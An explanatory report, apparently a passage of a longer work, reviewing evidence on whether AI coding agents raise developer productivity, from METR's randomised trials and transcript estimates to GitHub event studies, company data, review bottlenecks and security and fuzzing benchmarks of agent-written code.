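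Each developer listed real issues and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers recorded their active time until the change was ready to merge, including any work after a review. They left out the days spent waiting for a reviewer. The trial also left out the reviewer's time, which is part of the time needed to check the work.

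Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues estimated this by comparing tasks that the developers had expected to be equally long:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(predicted time without AI)

Change in time = e^β − 1

A β of about 0.174 corresponds to a 19% increase in completion time with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. Developers had predicted that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks.

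In the screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they could use AI. With AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 of the 119 minutes. These shares are rough because they come from 44 recordings and METR labelled the shorter ones first.

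Developers discarded much of what they checked. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer reported losing at least an hour trying to use the AI before going back to writing the code by hand. After other people had reviewed the pull requests, developers spent an average of 15 additional minutes working on each one made with AI and 9 on each one made without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

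### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, so their second estimate was off by 39 percentage points even though they had just done the work. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

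The developers were much better at predicting how long tasks would take than how much AI would help. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, so they could tell roughly where it would be more useful, but they overestimated how useful it would be.

It is unclear why working with AI felt faster. Some developers said it took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed, but others noticed no difference. Errors in the self-reported times don't explain the slowdown, which was 24% by those times and 25% by recording length on tasks with usable recordings.

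Becker and colleagues looked for other flaws in the trial. Developers wrote 47% more code per predicted hour when they could use AI, which may mean that some tasks grew, but the difference could also be due to chance. AI slowed developers who said their tasks had grown less than it slowed the others. Twenty-seven tasks had no completed review when the study ended, so the researchers filled in the average time spent after review. Even extreme assumptions about that time gave slowdowns between 14% and 23%.

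A more important limit is that the developers knew their code so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues caution that this does not hold in many other software settings. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, freelancers did a small, self-contained job, writing a web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with an interval of 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

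The two trials also had different standards for finished work. The freelancers had to pass automatic tests that they could see, while METR's developers had to satisfy their projects' reviewers. METR's standard captures more of the work needed to make code usable, but the researchers did not check afterwards whether the merged code was correct. They relied on the projects' strict reviews, which they say rarely let mistakes through.

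### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In February, METR (2026) published these estimates, with a minus sign for time saved:

| Developers | Change in task time | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
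|---|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out no effect. Michels and colleagues, who wrote the earlier review of vibe coding, say that the update left the first group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently misreading the minus sign and taking the 18% saving for another slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that instead present the saving as a proven 18% boost.

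METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

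In an invented example, 100 tasks each take 100 minutes by hand. An agent makes no difference to 60 of them but shortens each of the other 40 to 40 minutes, which saves 24% of the total time. If developers hold back 20 of the 40 tasks that the agent speeds up, the trial contains 80 tasks and finds a saving of only 15%. Randomly choosing which of those 80 tasks are done with the agent doesn't correct the estimate, because the 20 missing tasks were never submitted.

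Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If they gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Others ran agents in parallel and found it hard to say how long each task had taken, as in the two-agent example.

For these reasons, METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. That conclusion is stronger for time than for value. Some developers said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. The code from the two groups of tasks may therefore differ in quality, and the trial did not measure how much that difference was worth.

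METR's second trial appears to be the most recent randomised study of task times. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that the existing productivity studies all tested code completion or chat tools, not agents. METR's first trial is a partial exception, because developers used Cursor's agent on about half of the tasks that allowed AI, but agents have improved greatly since. Other experiments assign AI at random and count merged pull requests instead of timing tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft study, says that some of these experiments found no significant change and others found a significant increase.

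### Estimating time savings from transcripts

An easier approach is to estimate how long work already done with an agent would have taken without one. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One language model summarised the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. Dividing this estimate by the time the person spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

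METR's measure of time spent with AI was close to attended time. METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted each window once if the person typed at least one message to Claude Code in it, however many agents were running. A quick message therefore counted as ten minutes, while half an hour of reading code without typing a message could count as zero. If the developer in the earlier example wrote the prompt within one window and typed nothing during the review, the task would count as 10 minutes, a sixfold speedup.

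The method measures correctness mainly by the user's reaction. The model counted a request as successful if the user approved the result or moved on without complaining. If the shop's developer had accepted the faulty delivery code and started another task, the analysis would have credited the agent with the full time needed to write that code correctly. The model also processed each transcript separately, so it could miss that someone undid the work in a later session or started again after a failure.

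METR compared the model's time estimates with only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were too high. Separately, several staff members estimated their own daily time savings, and all of their answers were below the figures from the transcripts.

Another problem is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR examined eight pull requests by one staff member and found that about three and a half of them, accounting for 47% of the estimated time, were work of this kind. If an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would take an engineer a day, it saves a day of work only if someone would have built the dashboard anyway.

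Time savings on coding also have to be measured against the whole working day. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours with AI at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours (16 of coding and 4 of meetings), so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast. But if the researcher would have coded for only four hours without AI, that coding now takes one hour and the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, which is only 1.6 times as fast. The higher figure includes 12 hours' worth of extra coding, which may or may not be valuable.

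METR therefore calls the transcript results a soft upper bound on productivity gains. But it also thinks that trials built around one task at a time could understate the benefit of running several agents at once. In the transcripts, the person with the largest time savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR doesn't know whether running more agents caused the larger savings.

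Epoch AI has estimated how many hours of human work it would take to match the daily output of people working on OpenAI's Codex. Among 41 contributors, the share of working days with output equal to at least 24 hours of human work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this isn't causal evidence, because it doesn't know what the same people would have done without AI.

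### Asking people about speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median estimate was that they worked 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

The speed question asked how much longer tasks would take without AI, so answers could include time saved on tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick. The value questions were meant to exclude most of that saving. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Value meant whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Using AI to quickly build a dashboard that nobody needed should therefore raise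 a respondent's answer about speed much more than their answers about value.

Neither kind of question tests whether the work is correct. A developer who doesn't know that the delivery code is wrong will count it as valuable. METR looked closely at seven people who answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

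METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the trial in which developers misjudged their speed, but they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. The sample is also weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR found others through its staff's contacts.

Self-reports are more favorable than measurements in other research too. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) collected 167 results from studies of AI coding assistants and productivity. They classified 71% of the perception-based results as positive, compared with 55% of the objective ones. The two sets of results came mostly from different studies of different outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. Some survey questions also make harm hard to report.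 Someone who disagrees that a tool "improved" their productivity may mean that it had no effect or that it slowed them down.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of an agent's usefulness. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports a company survey in which 89.4% of developers said that Claude Code contributed moderately or significantly to their efficiency. The company sent six surveys to 500 people and received 405 responses, about 14% of the possible total. The results cover only code-related tasks, which make up 30% to 40% of project time. Even if an agent reduced the time for those tasks to zero, the whole project would be at most 1.67 times as fast.

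### Running a trial in a team

A team can choose at random which tasks allow the agent, or which people may use it. Randomising tasks lets the team compare each person's work with and without the agent, so differences in skill matter less, but people may leave out tasks they don't want to do by hand. Randomising people avoids that problem, but enthusiasts may refuse to join if they could lose the agent altogether, and a small team has too few people for their differences to average out.

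For most teams, randomising tasks is probably better, with one change to METR's method. Someone other than the developer should take the tasks from the team's existing queue, in order, before the coin flip. Developers can still object to doing a task without the agent, but the team should record each objection and how much time the developer expected the agent to save, so that it knows what kind of work is missing from the results.

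A team needs about 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true time saving of 20%, if times vary as much as in METR's first trial. With only 40 tasks, a measured saving of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval from a 46% saving to a 17% increase in time. A trial that small could reveal a very large effect or expose problems with the timing, but it couldn't show whether a modest saving was real.

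Before the first task, the team should write down what counts as finished. The same tests and the same kind of review should apply to work done with and without the agent, and reviewers should not know which changes involved the agent. Otherwise the agent can appear to save time because people accept worse work from it.

The clock should run until the team accepts the change or gives up on the task. The measured time should include failed attempts, repairs and review, and the team should record both attended and elapsed time. When agents work in parallel, timing a whole day or a batch of tasks is safer than dividing the minutes between agents. Each task should stay in its randomly assigned group even if the developer chose not to use the agent, because moving it would again let people choose the easy tasks for one group.

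The trial should continue after changes are accepted, because some errors appear only after release. Suppose a team does 20 tasks by hand at 60 minutes each and 20 with an agent at 25 attended minutes each. The totals are 1,200 and 500 minutes, so the team is 2.4 times as fast with the agent. Over the next three months, four of the agent's changes and one of the handwritten changes need repairs that take two hours each. The totals rise to 1,320 and 980 minutes, so the team is only about 1.35 times as fast with the agent.

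The team can also test whether code written with the agent is harder to work with later. It gives some of the accepted changes to developers who didn't write them and don't know which ones involved the agent, then times how long they take to add a feature. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment that did not find that code written with AI was harder for other developers to work with later.

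## Following changes through to release and use

Timed trials use the hours a change saves the developer as a proxy for V, the value of a correct change. But V is about zero if the team never releases the change or customers ignore it, however good the code is. To find out how much of agents' extra output reaches users, researchers have counted what developers produce at each stage, from lines of code to apps that people download.

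### Why the amount of code is weak evidence

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Google reports 75% for its own code, and Anthropic reports over 80% for its own. Neither figure measures how much useful software the company makes. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and an agent then adds 4,000 lines that duplicate existing functions. The agent's share is 80%, but its code adds no new functions. The share would also be 80% if the agent instead wrote 800 of the team's usual 1,000 lines, which might save the team time without adding to its output.

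*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a real software company where the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%, while the number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled. The number of unlabelled pull requests per developer must therefore have fallen by about four-fifths. If it had stayed the same, a 90% share would have meant a tenfold increase in the total.

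Line counts are also extremely uneven. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), developers who were about to start using agents changed almost 26,000 lines a week on average, but the median was only about 1,000 to 1,600, depending on which tool they adopted. A few people who added enormous files, perhaps generated or copied ones, probably account for most of the difference.

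A commit is a set of edits that a developer saves together with a short description. It is a more consistent unit than a line of code, but the shop's developer could save the delivery-fee change as one commit or five. A commit also comes before a pull request, although Quartz (2026) describes the paper's commits as code submitted for review.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used its tools. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents take a task, work alone and return a pull request.

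The researchers used a matched event study, which lines people up by the week they adopted a tool and compares their output before and after. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Both had to be active because people often try a new tool when they are busy. The researchers took the comparison from the previous year because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately by 2025. They then divided each person's weekly output by their average before adoption. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

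| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

The paper's headline results are cumulative increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases, which are the rounded sums in the last column. These sums combine autocomplete figures from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 with agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe any one group of developers. "Projects" means the number of different repositories a person contributed to in a week, so it doesn't count new products.

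The 741% rise in lines of code is the figure for interactive agents, but some accounts, including Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), attribute it to autonomous agents.

The increase may be smaller for releases than for lines of code partly because agents write wordier code, which would inflate line and file counts. Demirer and colleagues point out that wordiness wouldn't inflate commits, pull requests or releases, but the increases also shrink between those stages. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller commits, and found that lines per commit had not fallen.

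### How far to trust the percentages

Developers weren't assigned these tools at random, so adopters may have been about to produce more anyway. To see how large this bias could be, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run, and subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, made 14% more, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect. Docker may itself make people more productive, so they regard 23% as an upper limit on the bias. The 109% increase for interactive agents is far above that limit. The 36% increase for autocomplete is much closer to it, but the researchers cite earlier field experiments on autocomplete with similar results.

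The percentages are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so developers who do little count as much as those who do a lot. In the paper's example, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The paper gives 5% because it divides the average gain by the two developers' total. In the real data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter.

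The release estimates are the weakest. They cover only people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 of about 17,300 adopters. Anyone who published for the first time with an agent's help is missing, so the true gain could be larger. The results also differ widely between tools, with releases rising by 29% among adopters of Claude Code, 1.3% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% among adopters of Codex. The last two estimates are indistinguishable from zero, even though the Codex group's lines of code rose by 793%.

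A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. Bashi AI's 786 merged pull requests reached users in five production releases, an average of about 157 per release. If an agent had doubled the number of useful changes and the company had kept the same schedule, there would still have been five releases. Larger releases may therefore explain some of the apparent shortfall.

The paper has no direct measure of quality. The researchers infer it from app ratings and downloads, so a release containing the shop's £50 error counts the same as one without it. The developer data also exclude private repositories and any code that never reached a project's main branch.

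### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review, design and coordination. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can substitute for the other. When σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, so more code without more effort adds nothing. When σ is 1 or above, adding code can raise output without limit, even if human effort stays the same.

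If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output is multiplied by G:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights (θ = 0.5) and ten times as much code:

G = (0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

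Ten times the code therefore raises output at that stage by about 26%. Doubling the code would already raise it by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the available human effort limits output.

Equal weights are only an illustration. The weight that fits the data best is 0.75, which gives a 59% increase for ten times the code. Under the formula, the gain shrinks at each of the five steps from lines to releases, with most of the loss at the first. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the formula gives increases of 54% in files (51% observed), 30% in commits (36% observed), 19% in pull requests (11% observed), 13% in repositories (14% observed) and 9% in releases (10% observed).

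The match is close partly because the researchers chose σ and θ to fit those five numbers. With the same values, the model predicts much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than interactive agents produced. The researchers take this to mean that agents also help with the stages after writing code.

A team can also move the hours it saves on writing into reviewing, which the model rules out. The 26% is therefore a limit for a team that changes nothing else, not a forecast. The elasticity doesn't identify which kind of human effort is scarce, because the model treats an hour of review and an hour of deciding what to build as the same input.

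### New apps and their audiences

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in public stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the monthly number fell over a long period to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

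Total use of new apps did not rise with their supply. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google Play and Chrome) in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling before agents arrived.

The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that the extra apps did not benefit users, even by matching their tastes better. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. An app with fewer than ten ratings can also be valuable to a small group of users, or to many who never rate it.

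The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more attention to give. The data also cover little more than a year of agents, and an app may take longer than three months to find an audience. But these developers published their apps, so a queue for code review can't explain why total use stayed flat.

### What happened inside companies

Public repositories and app stores leave out most business software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers at a company that gave them AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

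The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They measured output by the number of pull requests each person wrote, merged or not, because merging also depends on the reviewer. Counting only merged pull requests barely changed the estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Across the company, it was nearly double in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

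The data don't suggest that developers split their work into more pull requests, though they had a reason to because they knew the company was counting them. The added pull requests were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in old ones. The researchers are confident that AI raised output, but not of the exact amount, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it.

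Each reviewer's load also doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. But because there were twice as many changes, about twice as many were reverted. The study doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

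Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, had a smaller effect. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* estimates that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted for the four months studied. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to existing AI tools. Engineers who had been opening more pull requests were more likely to try Copilot CLI, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. The Microsoft researchers acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

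Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University looked later in the development process, at whether companies finished more of the work they had planned. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data cover more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Chen and Stratton compared companies before and after they introduced agents, making use of the companies' different adoption dates, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*.

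| Measure | Change after agents arrived |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from pull request to merge | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Planned tasks and major features completed | no significant change |

Reviewers also asked for changes to nearly twice the share of pull requests. Planned tasks did not become larger or more complex, which rules out the simplest way companies could have done more work without raising the count. But "no significant change" could still include a small increase, and the press accounts give no margin of error, so companies may have finished modestly more.

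### Waiting for review

The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Pull requests may spend most of that time waiting, so it is a poor estimate of the effort of checking, c.

In a steady queue, the average number of open pull requests is the number that arrive each day times the average number of days each stays open. At the old average wait, a company that received 100 a week would have about 100 open at any time. With 23% more arrivals and the longer wait, it would have about 184.

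Waiting times can rise steeply even if each review takes no longer than before. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time to get through is:

Average time in weeks = 1 / (reviews possible per week − arrivals per week)

If a team can review 30 changes a week and receives 24, each change takes an average of a sixth of a week, or 1.2 days, from arrival to the end of review. If arrivals rise by an eighth, to 27 a week, that average doubles to a third of a week. At 30 arrivals a week, the queue grows without limit.

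Some projects respond by restricting submissions. *the final bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust. This protects the reviewers, but the project loses any good changes from strangers.

### Does checking absorb the gain?

Chen and Stratton call code review the bottleneck, and their data show reviewers doing more of it. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a survey of 1,528 software professionals by GitLab, which sells tools for reviewing and validating code. In that survey, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it.

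But a longer wait alone does not explain why companies finished no more planned work. If the queue is steady, every pull request eventually leaves it, so a delay of three and a half days makes little difference to a year's total. Checking can reduce finished work in other ways, such as by taking reviewers away from their own tasks or making developers redo or abandon more changes. Requests for changes nearly doubled, which suggests that at least some of this happened.

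The alternative explanation is that something other than coding speed limited how much work companies finished. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes among the constraints. A company that plans 50 features a quarter can't complete 60, however quickly its agents write code. Jellyfish, discussing an earlier version of the Harvard study, says companies may be using AI on low-risk maintenance instead of important features, or spending the saved time on testing and tidying old code. Some of that work is useful, but it wouldn't appear as new features.

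Neither explanation fits all the evidence. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests doubled despite limited reviewing capacity, because automated tools took over much of the reviewing and people looked less closely. In the app stores, there was a shortage of users. Rework and reviewing rose at the companies in the Harvard study, so checking probably explains part of the missing output, but the published results can't show how much.

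A team can find where its own changes are delayed by recording when someone approves each request, when the agent opens the pull request, when review starts, when the change merges and when it reaches users. Suppose a change takes one day to write, waits six days for review, spends one day in review and repair, and then waits 20 days for the next release. Eliminating review would save 7 of the 28 days, while releasing every week could save more. If the team often runs out of approved requests, neither step will produce many more features. To test whether review limits its output, the team could add reviewing hours in randomly chosen weeks and see whether it completes more requests after those weeks.

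The team should also record whether anyone uses each feature, because checking a change takes the same effort whether or not the feature is used. In the earlier example, a correct change was worth 120 minutes, and a checked change with an 80% chance of being correct was worth 35 minutes. If people use only 40% of the features and the rest are worth nothing, the average V falls to 48 minutes. Even if errors in unused features do no harm, which lowers the average L from 600 minutes to 240, the checked change is worth 38.4 − 14.4 − 25 = −1 minute.

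## Counting the errors that get through

An error does little harm in a feature that nobody uses, but a wrong change to a feature that people rely on can do damage for months before anyone notices. Until then, the team's count of merged changes includes it as a success.

The shop's delivery fee is wrong only for baskets of exactly £50, which are rare, so the first complaint may come weeks after release. A customer who loses £4 may never complain.

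Security holes can stay hidden longer, because ordinary customers don't trigger them. Suppose an agent adds a page for each order, with the order number in its web address, and the code never checks whether the person opening the page placed the order. Customers see their own orders and the tests pass. No one notices the hole until someone changes the number in the address and sees a stranger's order.

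Other errors break something elsewhere in the program. If the shop's refund code always includes £4 for delivery, the free-delivery change will make it refund money that some customers never paid. Whoever investigates will probably start with the refund code, which nobody has changed.

Some code works but is hard to change. An agent might copy the £50 threshold into the basket page, the confirmation email and the phone app. Nothing goes wrong until the shop raises the threshold and a developer updates only two of the three copies.

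Merges are counted long before the errors in the merged code are found. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used a static analyser, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the problems the fixes introduced were signs of poor structure. Likely bugs were less common but often severe. The researchers concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

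### Security holes in code that works

To measure how often working code is insecure, researchers test separately whether it works and whether it is secure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the code around the vulnerability and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, and other tests replayed a known attack on the running program.

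Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on only 25.1%. The researchers reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and resists the attack | The same, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
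| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, about 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were vulnerable to the attack. The reminder helped three of the four models a lot and barely changed how often their code worked, but most tasks still ended without a secure solution.

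In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that imports data from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote the service, ran 33 of its own checks and fixed a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The code used a file reader's default setting, which lets an uploaded file control what kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the safe setting.

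Agents did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. For security flaws that expose private information, the figure was 0.7%. A careful programmer routinely checks the length of a list, but has to think about who will use the program to know which data to withhold.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary changes. Every task involves code where a real project once had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured the harder public cases. They also had no human comparison, and the original code would have failed every security test because the tests were built to detect its vulnerability. The benchmark therefore shows that passing functional tests is poor evidence of security in risky code, but not that agents write less secure code than people do. A solution that passes the security tests may still be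 insecure, because they check only for the known vulnerability.

Other benchmarks give similar figures. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agents' working code had exploitable vulnerabilities. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) reports that the best agent on *SecureVibeBench* (2025) produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. It also describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues, first published in 2022, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to think it secure. That assistant only answered questions, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

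Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined how such vulnerabilities arise. They ran seven agent programs on 150 Python tasks, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Of 1,030 usable attempts, 252 passed the functional checks but were flagged by a security scanner or a risk score. The researchers read all 252 and confirmed that 170 were insecure.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a defence that the task needed. One task was to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. In another 52 cases, the agent added a vulnerability, often in a configuration file that nobody had requested. In the remaining 36, it wrote a defence that an attacker could get around. These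 cases had the highest average risk score of the three groups, and a reviewer who sees the defence may also assume that it works.

Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this is not a general failure rate. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and their scanner will have missed some holes. They also report that AI reviewers, which most of the multi-agent programs included, rarely flagged the confirmed holes. This is weak evidence of how many holes such reviewers catch, because the 170 cases are all ones that reached the final code.

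### Crashes and hangs

The most favourable evidence comes from Shafique and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, including the search tool `grep` and the build tool `make`, from their manuals and without access to the existing code. They then tested the new and existing programs by fuzzing, feeding them large amounts of random or mutated input and watching for crashes and hangs. They traced every failure to its cause and counted each distinct fault once.

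| | Crashes | Hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard versions | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Agent-written versions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both crashes in the agent-written programs came from existing libraries that the standard versions also use. The agent's own code had none of the memory errors that crashed several of the standard programs, some of which people have maintained for decades.

The agent-written programs hung in three cases and the standard programs in four, although the paper describes the agent-written code as more likely to hang. Hangs did make up a larger share of the agent-written code's failures, three of five compared with four of 19. In two of the agent-written programs' three hangs, the standard version hung for the same reason. The agent caused the third by using such a slow method in its version of `ptx`, an indexing program, that a 100 MB file took about 10 minutes instead of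 15 seconds.

Separate agents audited each of these programs against its manual and then for security, with many rounds for the larger programs, and a person settled unclear points. The result therefore shows what agents can produce when their work is checked this much.

Fuzzing also can't detect a program that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. The agent's `make` passed all the agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, but at first it could build little more than a simple program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, and the repairs took about another week. Eleven options in `less`, which displays text files, had no effect, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. A missing feature can even prevent a crash. The agent's file-transfer program avoided one of the standard version's failures because it silently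 discards accented and other non-English characters at its prompt.

### Tracing later bugs to the change that caused them

For changes in ordinary projects, researchers have to infer errors from what people did afterwards, such as reverting the change. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Maintainers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the rate of human ones, and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were indistinguishable from the human rate.

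A revert happens only if someone notices the error, traces it and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. Nobody would revert the shop's delivery change to fix a single character. An agent that gets mostly small, safe tasks will also have few reverts, however careless it is.

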